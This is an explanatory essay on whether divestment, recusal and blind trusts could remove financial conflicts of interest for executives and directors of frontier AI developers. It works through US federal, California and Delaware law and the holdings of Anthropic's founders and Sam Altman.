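# Divestment, recusal and blind trusts for people who direct world-altering AI decisions

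## What are divestment, recusal and blind trusts, and which AI decisions are in question?

Divestment, recusal and blind trusts are remedies for conflicts of interest. Someone has a conflict of interest when they must judge on others' behalf and have an interest of their own that could distort the judgment, whether or not it does. An official can divest by selling or giving away the asset that creates the conflict, or recuse themselves by taking no part in the decision. An official who uses a blind trust still owns their wealth but hands control of it to an independent trustee, who manages and trades it without telling them what the trust holds. Governments have used all three for decades, mostly for people such as regulators and agency heads, whose shares might rise or fall with a rule or contract they handle.

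At frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, a chief executive and a handful of directors could come to decide whether to use a new system in a way that changes the world's course for everyone, or to hold it back. Many of these people own stock in their company, and its value may depend on what they decide. Whether divestment, recusal and blind trusts, which were made for officials, could make them fit to decide depends on what a conflict of interest is and what each tool removes.

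### Conflict of interest as a risk to judgment

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medical ethics. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, Dennis Thompson (1993) distinguished a primary interest, which a person's professional duties determine, from a secondary interest, such as money. For a doctor, the patient's welfare is the primary interest and a payment from a drug company is a secondary one. A conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which the secondary interest tends to unduly influence judgment about the primary one. Researchers have since applied the definition beyond doctors. For example, *The juggling act of pharmacists in Sweden* applies it to people who are both health professionals and retail employees.

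*Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a 2009 National Academies text by a committee of the US Institute of Medicine, builds on Thompson's work. It describes a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk, and holds that the conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest influences anyone. Saying that someone has a conflict therefore describes their position and does not accuse them of anything. Most secondary interests are legitimate, and some are desirable. They become objectionable when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. The committee also counted career advancement, recognition and favours to friends as secondary interests. It defended the usual focus on money on the grounds that money, though not necessarily more corrupting than ambition, is easier to measure and to regulate fairly.

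People with a conflict of interest often reply that they are honest. Thompson and Archon Fung, a political scientist at Harvard, call this the "honesty claim". The Ash Center's *Avoiding conflict over conflicts of interest* gives their examples. Allies of Donald Trump vouched for his integrity when he mixed official and private business, and Hillary Clinton said that only the interests of the American people had guided her when critics raised her family's foundation. Fung and Thompson answer that officials may deceive themselves about their own motives. Discussing an older conflict-of-interest statute, the US Supreme Court similarly observed that a financial stake can impair the judgment of "even the most well-meaning men".

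The National Academies committee considered two alternatives, investigating a person's motive and waiting to judge the decision by its results. Outsiders can seldom establish a motive, and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. Most of the people a decision affects lack the knowledge to assess its results, and even experts may be unable to do so until the damage has occurred. This delay is a greater problem when a decision is larger and harder to reverse, so it is a serious concern for AI.

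*Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* argues that an interest creates a conflict only when someone makes expert judgments on behalf of others who rely on them. Whether a company director's shares create a conflict therefore depends largely on whose behalf she is acting on. If she judges for the shareholders alone, owning shares brings her interest closer to theirs, which is one reason companies pay executives in stock. But if the decision would change the world for everyone, and she ought to judge it on everyone's behalf, the same shares become a secondary interest.

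The concept can also be applied too broadly. Fung and Thompson describe an education economist whom the rules barred from working on federal student loans because she still owed money on her own, as tens of millions of Americans do. Remedies for financial conflicts also don't need to exclude people with opinions. US rules require most executive officials to be disinterested, meaning that they have no material financial stake in the outcome, but leave them free to hold political, religious or moral views about it.

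### What each remedy changes

An official who divests gives up an asset that their decisions could make more valuable, but keeps the job and the power to make those decisions. No US statute requires divestment across the whole executive branch, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Assets and Conflict of Interest Regulation in the Executive Branch* (2014), but some laws forbid particular holdings for particular posts. A governor of the Federal Reserve may not own bank stock, and the head of the Federal Aviation Administration may not own stock in an aeronautical company. An agency can also order a sale when the official would otherwise have to stay out of work that is central to the job. Officials can postpone capital gains tax on a sale that ethics rules require if they obtain a certificate beforehand and reinvest the proceeds in permitted property.

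Recusal means that an official keeps the asset but takes no part in the decision or the preparation for it. The US criminal statute on conflicts of interest covers recommendations, advice and investigation as well as approval, and the regulations add direct supervision of a subordinate who does the work. A department head who drafts the options, briefs the staff and then leaves the room for the vote has therefore not recused herself. To recuse herself, an official only has to tell whoever assigns the work and then stay out of it, but somebody else must be available to take it over.

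A blind trust limits what the owner knows about her stake. Under the US rules in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), the Office of Government Ethics must certify the trust, and the trustee must be a bank or an investment adviser with no past ties to the owner. The owner may express a general preference, such as income over long-term growth, and receives a quarterly figure for the total value, but she may not learn what the trust holds. The trust becomes blind only gradually, because she remembers what she put in. The rules treat each original asset as a continuing conflict until the trustee reports that the trust no longer holds it or that it is worth less than $1,000.

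The choice of remedy depends on the job and the asset. *Resolving Conflicts of Interest*, an archived Office of Government Ethics guide for federal employees, describes recusal as often appropriate, unless nobody else can readily do the work or the work is critical to the post. The agency may then direct the employee to sell the asset. If neither recusal nor sale is reasonable, for example because the employee cannot leave the partnership that holds the asset, an authorized official may grant a waiver, which lets the employee take part despite a known conflict. Certified trusts are rare. Agencies and ethics boards can also combine remedies. In 2002, New York City's Conflicts of Interest Board advised the new mayor, Michael Bloomberg, to recuse himself from all matters relating to his company, and to sell his large stock holdings and move the money into professionally managed mutual funds.

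Unlike all of these, disclosure leaves the official owning the holding, knowing about it and making the decision. The only change is that other people know about the holding too. Ethics staff use US disclosure forms to find conflicts, which they then resolve by other means. On its own, disclosure works only if someone notices the information and can act on it, and Fung and Thompson expect it to be insufficient in many cases. It may even do harm. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people discount a biased adviser's advice too little even after the adviser discloses the bias, and that disclosure can lead advisers to exaggerate further, partly because they feel they have earned the right to. Other researchers dispute how general this is, and argue that disclosure reduces bias when the audience can punish bad advice.

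Fung's *What are conflicts of interest and what can be done about them?* points out that rule-makers often had moderately wealthy people in mind. The median US senator had $1.75 million in 2018, and divestment, recusal and blind trusts usually work well at that level. Officials have found them difficult to apply to multibillionaires, because their holdings are so large and spread over so much of the economy.

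### Decisive action

Ordinary company governance can handle most decisions at a frontier developer, such as prices, hiring and product launch dates. The hard cases concern decisive action, which is a step by one AI developer that would change the world's course for everyone and that nobody could easily undo.

A decisive action is similar to a "pivotal act", a term from the literature on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend). The forum post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* attributes the definition to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and dates the term's spread to 2020 and 2021. Under that definition, a pivotal act makes a large positive difference that would still matter a billion years later, and Yudkowsky tried to keep people from using the term more loosely. Researchers at first also used "pivotal" for harmful events on that scale, but by late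 2021 they reserved it for good ones. Decisive action is broader in one respect, because it includes actions that turn out badly, and the people who must choose such an action do not know in advance how it will turn out.

The best-known version has one developer stop all the others. Critch (2022) argues against it in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. The case for it is that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and if the first group to build a safe system lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one in time, so the first group should use its system to shut the others down. Critch accepts the danger and agrees that somebody may need to stop a reckless project. He rejects the conclusion because a developer with striking capabilities can demonstrate them to influential outsiders, who can then help bring in regulation. He also thinks that merely intending to act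 alone frightens rivals and pushes them to race. He would let humanity develop emergency ways to stop an out-of-control AI system, but he would not have AI developers plan them. A sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, argues for many acts by many people and institutions instead of a single act, which would take more coordination but involve less extreme risk.

Critch's objection is about the danger of the act and the developer's standing to take it, so it would apply even if nobody at the developer owned shares. Personal wealth adds a separate doubt about whether the people who choose such an act can weigh it properly.

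### A trillion-dollar example

An example with invented figures makes that doubt easier to examine. Suppose a frontier developer is worth $1 trillion and its chief executive owns 1% of it. The board has seven members: the chief executive, two other executives with stock, two investors, and two people without stock. They have a week to choose between two options. Under option A, the developer uses a new system to stop all rivals from building equally capable ones, and the directors expect the company's value to rise by 20%. Under option B, the developer halts its own best system for a year.

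| | Company | Chief executive's 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Value today | $1 trillion | $10 billion |
| Option A, a rise of 20% | gain of $200 billion | gain of $2 billion |
| Option B, for each 1% fall in value | loss of $10 billion | loss of $100 million |

Nobody on the board can say exactly what B would cost, but a year without its best product would presumably lower the company's value. If the value fell by 10%, the chief executive would lose $1 billion, and choosing A over B would be worth $3 billion to her. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* notes that the benefit in a conflict of interest may also lie in avoiding harm, so a refusal to stop can be as suspect as a decision to act.

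Whether a person has a financial incentive to favor action or restraint depends on what they own. An investor with most of her money in a rival company would lose from A and might gain from B, so her vote for restraint would deserve as much scrutiny as the chief executive's vote for action.

None of this settles which option is right. A may prevent a disaster if the rivals are reckless, and B may prevent one if the new system is unreliable. A chief executive who thought only of the public could conceivably choose either. But one option is worth $2 billion to her, so her colleagues cannot tell in a week whether she would have reached the same view without the money, and she may not be able to tell either. Five of the seven directors also have money in the outcome. The two without stock do not, but they serve a company that stands to gain $200 billion, which is an organizational interest separate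 from anyone's own assets.

She might also deny any conflict by arguing that the company's success and the world's safety coincide. Charles Wilson, a former head of General Motors, made a similar argument in the 1950s at the hearings on his appointment as US secretary of defense, saying he had long thought that what was good for the country was good for General Motors, and vice versa. Fung treats this as a mistaken denial of a conflict. The chief executive's version would be hardest to defend under Option B, since a year's halt might be best for everyone else and still make her company lose its lead.

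## Would existing conflict-of-interest rules cover a decision that affects everyone?

The chief executive in the trillion-dollar example would gain $2 billion if her company stopped its rivals. Whether that gain would legally count as a conflict of interest depends on which law applies to her. The US federal government has a strict criminal statute for federal officials, and California has a different test for state and local ones. Delaware, where many large US companies incorporate, has much looser rules for directors under its company law. Only company law could apply to her today. The public-sector rules still matter because lawmakers designed them for people who decide on the public's behalf, and they are the obvious models for regulating AI executives in the same way.

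### The federal criminal statute

Congress passed 18 U.S.C. 208 in 1962 and has amended it several times since. Its text in the United States Code, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), makes it an offense for an official to participate "personally and substantially" in a "particular matter" in which she knows she has a financial interest. *Disqualifying financial interests* (2011), in the Code of Federal Regulations, also requires the matter to have a "direct and predictable effect" on that interest.

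Participation includes preparatory work, so an official who recuses herself must give that up too. The statute covers her own financial interests and also treats those of her spouse, minor child, business partner and outside employer as hers. It applies only if she knows about the interest, which is why a blind trust can help. There must also be a close causal link between the government's decision and the official's finances, according to *18 U.S.C. § 208*, a summary from the Office of Government Ethics. That office can exempt interests that are too remote or too small to affect an official's work, and an agency can grant an individual waiver.

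The statute covers officers and employees of the executive branch and the independent agencies, officials of the District of Columbia, and the directors and staff of Federal Reserve banks. It does not cover the president, the vice president, members of Congress or federal judges, because section 202(c) of the same title (text on GovInfo) excludes them from the terms "officer" and "employee". A president with shares in a frontier developer could therefore approve or forbid a decisive action without breaking section 208.

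The statute doesn't cover private executives either. If a chief executive joined the government part-time, as a "special Government employee" for up to 130 days a year, the statute would cover her government work but not her decisions at her own company, because the offense is taking part in a matter as a government officer or employee.

### What counts as a particular matter

Even for the officials it covers, the statute does not reach every decision that affects their wealth, because it applies only to particular matters. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2021) defines these as matters focused on the interests of specific persons or of "a discrete and identifiable class of persons". Contracts and legal claims qualify, and policy and legislation can too if they focus narrowly on such a class, but the definition excludes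 broad policy directed to the interests of a large and diverse group.

Two examples in the regulation show what counts as a particular matter. An Agriculture Department regulation that applies only to companies operating meat-packing plants is one, so an official with a substantial holding in a meat packer would normally have to stay out of it. A Labor Department change to health and safety rules for all US employers is not, so the same official could work on it, even though the meat packer might gain or lose as an employer.

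Without this limit, the rule could disqualify every official from tax and farm policy, because all of them pay taxes and buy food. Congress made a similar allowance for interests that officials hold by birthright in a Native American tribe. Those interests do not disqualify them unless the matter involves the tribe, its land or its claims fund as a specific party. In both cases, the official shares the interest with many other people.

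To apply the statute to the trillion-dollar example, suppose a federal official owned the chief executive's 1% stake and had the power to choose between the two options.

| Element | Option A: stop all rivals | Option B: halt the company's own system for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Personal and substantial participation | Yes, if she decides, recommends or advises | Yes, on the same terms |
| Particular matter | Probably, because the order targets a small class of AI developers | Yes, because it concerns one named company |
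| Known financial interest | Yes, $10 billion in shares | Yes, the same shares |
| Direct and predictable effect | Probably, because stopping rivals would raise the company's value | Probably, because a year without its best product would lower it, though nobody knows by how much |

The statute would probably cover both options, even though each could affect the whole world, because the test is whose interests the decision focuses on. The official might describe Option A more broadly, as a policy to protect the entire population from unsafe AI. That would strengthen her case, but the order would still apply to a few companies.

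A decision without such a narrow target is harder to classify. Suppose the same official must decide whether all US employers may use AI systems for work that the law now reserves for licensed professionals. This resembles the Labor Department example, so it may not be a particular matter. If allowing this would save every American $1,000 and raise the developer's value by 20%, the official would gain $2 billion, two million times as much as someone who gained only the saving. Under this test, a decision may look less like a conflict the more people it affects, even when one person gains far more than anyone else.

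Government lawyers have sometimes read the statute more widely. In 1987 the Justice Department issued a stricter interpretation, under which general policy questions could also create a conflict if they had a direct and predictable effect on an official's holdings. The Los Angeles Times' *Baker May Be Forced to Sell Bank Holdings* reported that this could cover an enormous range of decisions on international economic policy, so James Baker, the new secretary of state, would have to sell his bank stock or ask for a waiver. He had a waiver by August 1990, according to a critical account in The Texas Observer (1992). A wide definition can therefore disqualify senior officials from so much of their work that the government has to exempt them from the rule.

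### California's comparison with the public

California avoids part of this problem by comparing a decision's financial effect on the official with its effect on the public. The California Code of Regulations' *Basic Rule and Guide to Conflict of Interest Regulations* requires state and local officials to stay out of decisions that will have a reasonably foreseeable, material financial effect on them, "distinguishable from the effect on the public generally".

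*Public Generally*, from California's Fair Political Practices Commission, explains how to make the comparison. To rely on the exception, an official must establish that the decision affects a significant segment of the public, usually at least 25% of the people, businesses or properties in her jurisdiction, and that the effect on her own interest is not unique compared with the effect on that segment. The commission's amended text from November 2024, also titled *Public Generally*, keeps both requirements.

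"Unique" has a broad meaning here. In the version that took effect in June 2021, it includes a disproportionate effect on the income the official's business can produce. It also includes an equal percentage change to every business if the official's business is much larger than the others. If a decision raised the value of every company by 20%, a shop worth $1 million would gain $200,000 and the frontier developer would gain $200 billion. An official with a stake in the developer could not use the equal percentages as a defense.

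Options A and B would easily affect a quarter of the public, but the chief executive would fail the other half of the test for both, because the effect on her company would be far out of proportion to the effect on other businesses. She would also fail it for the decision about licensed work, which the federal statute might not cover. Urgency would not exempt her, because the 2021 version's special rule for decisions under an official state of emergency also applies only where there is no unique effect on the official's interest.

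She might reply that if Option A prevents a catastrophe, it will save her life and everyone else's, and that $2 billion is trivial by comparison. This would not help her under California's test, which compares only financial effects. A better answer to her argument is that the money may have influenced her estimate of how likely the catastrophe was.

Of the two public-sector tests, California's is the better model for decisive action, because a person can make a large private gain from a decision no matter how many others it affects. But the test applies only to public officials, so extending it to a company's board would require new legislation.

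### Who is disinterested under Delaware law

Delaware's definition, in section 144 of its General Corporation Law, compares a director with the company's other stockholders. The state amended the section in 2025, and Counsel Stack reproduces the text. The section deals mainly with transactions in which a director, officer or controlling stockholder has a personal interest. Approval by disinterested directors can shield such a transaction from challenge in court. Vice Chancellor Will, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, has called it "powerful protection for conflicted transactions".

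A director is disinterested if she is not a party to the transaction, has no material interest in it, and has no material relationship with anyone who does. A material interest is a benefit, including the avoidance of a loss, that one would reasonably expect to impair her objectivity, other than a benefit that would go to "the corporation or the stockholders generally". If the company is listed on a stock exchange and its board finds that a director meets the exchange's independence rules, the law presumes that she is disinterested in a transaction to which she is not a party. A challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to rebut that presumption.

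Under Option A, the chief executive's shares would rise by 20%, and so would everyone else's. Her $2 billion gain is therefore a benefit to the stockholders generally, and the definition has no equivalent of California's rule about larger holdings. Option B gives the same result, because all stockholders would share the loss in proportion. But the investor on the board who has most of her money in a rival company would gain from Option B in a way that other stockholders would not, so she may well have a material interest. This definition could therefore give her a conflict because she gains from restraint, but it would not give the chief executive one for gaining $2 billion from action.

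Section 144 defines these terms only for its own purposes, and neither option is a deal between the company and a director. But the section's approach reflects Delaware's expectation that directors of an ordinary company will maximize its long-term value for stockholders. If that is a director's whole job, owning stock gives the director a reason to do it well.

### Section 365(c) and the public benefit corporation

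That reasoning is harder to apply to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a benefit to people other than its stockholders. Section 365(a) of the same law requires the board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the benefit named in the charter. Anthropic is the clearest example among frontier developers. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by its outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the company as a Delaware public benefit corporation with a mission to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". An Anthropic director who owns stock therefore has a personal financial stake in one of the interests she must balance.

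Under section 365(c) of the current Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a director's ownership of the company's stock "shall not alone" create a conflict of interest when she makes a balancing decision, unless that ownership would create a conflict if the company were not a public benefit corporation. Delaware added this language in 2020, and Faegre Drinker's *New Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* describes it as a clarification.

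The exception is narrow. In an ordinary company, stock creates a conflict when it gives a director something that other stockholders do not get. For example, if the chief executive's contract promised her a block of new shares once the company reached a value of $1.2 trillion, Option A would bring her a private benefit, and a court could find a conflict. But her existing 1% would rise in value along with everyone else's stock, so the exception would probably not apply to it. The word "alone" also leaves room for a court to consider her stock together with other facts, such as a close tie to someone who would profit separately.

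The clause matters because under section 365(b), a director satisfies her duties to the company and its stockholders if her balancing decision is informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". If owning stock made her interested, she would lose that protection.

Delaware's Court of Chancery first ruled on these duties in July 2026, in a case about MPower Financing, which lends to international students. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) sets out the facts. MPower was short of cash, and two lenders offered a rescue that could raise their share of its stock from about 25% to about 85%. The directors one lender had chosen recused themselves, and a committee of three independent directors approved the final deal. Other stockholders sued and lost. Directors of an ordinary company must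 seek the best price for stockholders when they sell control, but the court held that MPower's directors did not have to. It also applied the protection in section 365(b). *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, reports that the court read the "sound judgment" condition as ruling out only corporate waste.

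The ruling does not settle how far section 365(c) goes, because the stockholders conceded that the committee was disinterested. The lender's designees had an ordinary conflict because they had ties to the other side of the deal. No court has yet ruled in a written decision on whether a director with billions of dollars in stock can weigh its value against public safety and still count as disinterested.

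Other frontier developers have also used the public benefit corporation form. In February 2025, *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering the form, and OpenAI converted its for-profit arm into a Delaware public benefit corporation that October. The paper also listed xAI as an adopter, but this is weak evidence about xAI today because companies can leave the form, and Delaware made leaving easier in 2020. Section 365 does not apply to developers inside ordinary corporations, such as Google. Still, the form is no longer rare. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counted nearly two dozen that traded on public markets in 2026 or planned to.

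### The case for and against the provision

Supporters of section 365(c) can point out that most founders own stock and that young companies often pay their leaders in it. If ordinary stock ownership created a conflict, few directors of a public benefit corporation could use the protection in section 365(b), and companies would have a reason not to become one. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) compares that protection to the business judgment rule, under which courts leave informed and disinterested decisions alone unless they amount to waste. A board needs this freedom to choose the public's interest over profit. If the directors picked Option B and the company lost $100 billion in value, stockholders could argue, without section 365(c), that the directors were not disinterested because they owned stock, even though they had voted against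 their own financial interest.

The main objection is that the clause removes a conflict that the corporate form itself creates. Once a director must judge on behalf of people other than stockholders, her shares become a secondary interest in Thompson's sense. Section 365(c) also sets no upper limit on holdings, so it treats a director with $10,000 in stock the same as a chief executive with $10 billion.

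The plaintiff in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a 2024 Delaware case about Meta, made a related argument about ordinary companies. A company can profit from pollution if nobody makes it pay for the damage, but an investor who owns a little of every company bears part of that damage through her other holdings. A director with most of her wealth in one company bears less of it, so the plaintiff argued that she has a conflict with diversified investors. The same conflict could arise at an AI developer that earns money from a dangerous system while the rest of the economy bears the risk. Delaware law did not adopt this view, and directors of ordinary companies still owe their duty to the value of their own company. One practical difficulty is that the argument would expose a very large number of business decisions to lawsuits.

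The rest of the statute gives the public little help. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to members of the public merely because they have an interest in the company's stated benefit or are affected by its conduct. Under section 365(c), if a director has no conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of limiting the director's liability and covering their legal costs, unless the charter provides otherwise. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and section 367 requires those suing to own at least 2% of the shares between them, which would be a $20 billion stake in an unlisted company worth $1 trillion. In a listed company, $2 million in stock is enough.

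These limits on who can sue also weaken the case for simply repealing section 365(c). Only stockholders could use the change in court, and they would have more reason to challenge a costly pause than a profitable action. A developer that wants a stricter standard can adopt one itself. Its charter can make a failure to balance competing interests a breach of the duty of loyalty, and its board can require directors with large holdings to recuse themselves or sell.

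## Would selling their shares make AI leaders impartial?

A board that ordered its chief executive to sell her shares would be copying a procedure the US government designed for its own officials. Congress lets officials defer the tax on such a sale, and their salaries are not paid in stock. An AI executive cannot defer the tax, and she may also have trouble finding a buyer. A sale would therefore cost her more than it costs an official, and because she is paid in stock, she could soon own shares in the company again.

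### How a US official sells

A nominee for a senior federal post signs an ethics agreement listing the assets she will sell and the outside positions she will give up. Federal regulations normally give her three months from Senate confirmation to do both.

A forced sale can bring a large tax bill, which might keep people with valuable holdings out of government. As the Office of Government Ethics (2004) explained, Congress addressed this in the Ethics Reform Act of 1989 by letting the office's director issue certificates of divestiture. The Code of Federal Regulations bars the director from issuing one for property an official has already sold. The director must also find that the sale is reasonably necessary to comply with conflict-of-interest rules, unless a congressional committee has made the sale a condition of confirmation.

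Section 1043 of the tax code, *Sale of property to comply with conflict-of-interest requirements*, lets the official defer tax on her gain if she buys "permitted property", which means US government debt or diversified investment funds, within 60 days of the sale. She then owes tax immediately only on her gain or the part of the sale price she did not reinvest, whichever is smaller. Suppose she sells shares for $10 million, of which $9 million is gain. If she puts $8 million into a diversified fund, she pays tax now on $2 million. If she reinvests all $10 million, she pays no tax on the gain until she sells the fund.

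### The same sale for an AI chief executive

The chief executive in the trillion-dollar example owns 1% of her company, a stake worth $10 billion. If she founded the company and paid almost nothing for her shares, nearly all of the sale price would be capital gain. The top federal rate on long-term capital gains is 23.8%, including a surtax on investment income.

| | Official with a certificate | AI chief executive |
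|---|---|---|
| Sale price | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Federal tax due now | None, if she reinvests it all within 60 days | About $2.4 billion |
| Left to invest | $10 billion | About $7.6 billion |

She would pay $2.4 billion in tax to give up a possible $2 billion gain from Option A, in which her company stops its rivals. This overstates the cost somewhat, since she would owe the tax anyway if she sold later. But many founders never sell most of their stock, and few would volunteer to pay so much so early.

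Only Congress could give her the tax deferral, because the U.S. Code limits it to executive branch employees, federal judicial officers, and their spouses and dependent children. The law excludes special Government employees, so she would not qualify by advising the government part-time. State officials cannot use the deferral either, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Individuals Eligible for Certificates of Divestiture* (1995). Extending it to AI executives would cost the Treasury relatively little, because the Treasury would collect most of the tax later. The obvious political objection is that Congress would be granting a multibillion-dollar deferral to some of the richest people in the country.

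She may also be unable to find a buyer. If her company is private, she needs an investor willing to buy $10 billion in stock, and often the company's consent. If it goes public, she will usually still have to wait, because banks usually require a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a fixed period after a company lists (Financial Express, *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*). Anthropic listed in November 2026, and Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that its founders' lock-up can last up to 365 days, though some of their shares may be released after about 180.

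In the example, the board has one week. By then the chief executive knows what her company may do, and insider trading law forbids her to sell shares based on important information that the public lacks. Executives can arrange sales in advance under a fixed plan, but US rules make them wait at least 90 days before the first sale. Divestment can therefore help only if she finishes it before anyone knows that a decisive action is near.

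A chief executive who sold her shares could regain a stake through her next pay package. Anthropic's founders, for example, hold stock and still receive more. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, found that each founder's reported total included 639,500 restricted stock units (promises of shares) due to vest within 60 days. At the offering price of $83, those units were worth about $53 million. To keep its chief executive disinterested, a board would have to pay her in cash and forbid her to buy the stock back after the decision.

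The permitted property also works less well at this scale. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports that MSCI was adding Anthropic to its indexes at the end of November, which obliged the funds that track them to buy its shares. If the chief executive put her $7.6 billion into a fund that held 2% of its money in her company, she would again own about $150 million of its shares and would gain $30 million from Option A. That is far less than $2 billion, but no ethics office would ignore it. Holding government debt instead would be safer.

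### Sam Altman, who has almost no shares to sell

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is already close to the position divestment is meant to produce. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and never gave him direct equity, and his 2024 salary was $66,000, according to Mint. In an October 2026 Vanity Fair interview, he said he had only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run (summarized in Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*).

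Altman's money is in other companies, some of which do business with OpenAI. In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, Musk's lawyer presented a list of nine such companies. Altman's stakes in them were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Investor.bg, a Bulgarian outlet relaying Reuters.

| Company | Business | Altman's stake at the end of 2025 |
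|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy | Nuclear fusion | $1.7 billion |
| Stripe | Financial software | $633 million |
| Retro Biosciences | Anti-ageing drugs | $258 million |
| Cerebras | AI chips | $3.2 million |
| Reddit | Online forums | Sold by then; over $600 million when it listed in 2024 |

The other four were Lattice, Humane, Software Applications and Formation Bio. A small stake can accompany a large deal. Cerebras, his smallest holding in the table, had a $10 billion computing contract with OpenAI. The date of a sale also matters. OpenAI negotiated a content partnership with Reddit in May 2024, so selling his Reddit shares later could not remove the conflict he had during those talks.

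Altman said in his defence that he had stepped back from key discussions with companies he had invested in. He said he had been kept out of the 2024 Helion deal on both sides and had not signed it, and that OpenAI's board was to approve the final terms of the Reddit deal.

Musk was seeking $150 billion and Altman's removal as an executive and director. His claims included breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and Altman denied them. The list of holdings shows what Altman owned, but not that he misused his position. Altman was still running OpenAI in October.

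The official inquiries were also at an early stage when the list became public. The week before, the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform had asked Altman for information about OpenAI's policies on conflicts of interest. On the day of the hearing, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine OpenAI's documents before its expected stock market listing. They said Altman's conduct raised serious legal questions, but neither request was a finding of wrongdoing. The commission declined to comment.

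A proposed investment in Helion shows how much a chief executive without shares in his own company can stand to gain from its decisions. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Mint, Altman proposed that OpenAI put about $500 million into Helion in a deal that would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, up from $5.4 billion. If his $1.7 billion stake had risen in proportion, it would have been worth about $11 billion, before allowing for the shares that new investors received. On paper he could have gained over $9 billion, more than four times what the invented chief executive would make by stopping all her rivals.

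OpenAI refused the investment, so its internal checks had some effect. But it agreed to a contract that lets it buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, and Helion has cited the contract in talks with investors. The contract gives Altman an indirect stake in OpenAI's growth. If OpenAI chose something like Option B and halted its best system for a year, it might need less power, and the contract might look less valuable. This financial incentive against halting would be smaller and less certain than the one from owning OpenAI shares.

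A divestment rule for AI leaders would therefore have to cover suppliers, customers and rivals as well as the developer. Altman would have to make a very large sale, since Mint describes a portfolio of hundreds of startups. Many of these are presumably private and hard to sell, and Mint says he has pledged startup shares as collateral for a line of credit with JPMorgan. The rule would also require someone to know what he owns. Some of the directors who briefly removed him in 2023 felt they lacked the information to tell how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals. The new board set up a committee to review such conflicts and strengthened its policy, but never published the details.

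Altman now says that taking no equity was a mistake. He told Vanity Fair that most people do not think about the world that way, and called the lack of equity a "big trust-destroying thing". He may be right about the public's reaction. When a leader with no shares works this hard, people look for another motive, and with Altman they found his outside investments. He also said he had no more "stuff" he wanted to buy. When asked whether he did the job for power, he said this "would be closer to true", and spoke of having an impact and leaving a mark. Selling shares does not address that motive, and taking a decisive action would presumably satisfy it better than any other decision he could make.

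### The founders of Anthropic

Anthropic's seven founders are in the opposite position. The company's amended prospectus, reproduced by Financial Express, lists each of them as holding between 241 million and 245 million shares on 30 September 2026, including some options and stock units. The company priced its offering at $83 a share on 18 November. Novaknown reports that each founder sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering for about $280 million. Each kept about 237 million shares.

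The share price then fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November (CNA, *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*) and closed at $121.04 on 3 December (finanzen.at, *Anthropic Just Got More Good News. Is the AI Stock a Buy?*, 2026).

| Share price | Value of one founder's 237 million shares |
|---|---|
| $73.85, the low on 25 November | $17.5 billion |
| $83, the offering price | $19.7 billion |
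| $121.04, the close on 3 December | $28.7 billion |

Each founder's wealth rose by about $11 billion on paper in eight days, and selling shares in the offering barely reduced their conflict of interest. Each $1 rise in the share price adds $237 million to a founder's wealth, so a rise of $1.20 is worth more than all the shares each of them sold. A decision that raised the company's value by 20% from the December price would add about $5.7 billion to each founder's wealth.

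When Anthropic went public, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Altman made a similar promise to Vanity Fair. He said that if OpenAI's mission and its returns to investors ever conflict, the mission will take priority, and if the share price falls, "then it falls". Both men may mean it, but their promises are examples of what Fung and Thompson call the honesty claim, and they do not change what either man stands to gain.

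Each founder has also pledged to give 80% of their stake in Anthropic to philanthropy. Canelakes cites an Associated Press estimate that the pledges were worth $112 billion at the offering price. At the December price, they would be worth about $160 billion. The prospectus calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients. Some of the giving has already begun, and Lichtenberg notes that 4.6 million of the shares listed under Dario Amodei's name sit in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts. He no longer owns those shares, but he still votes them. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, who thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

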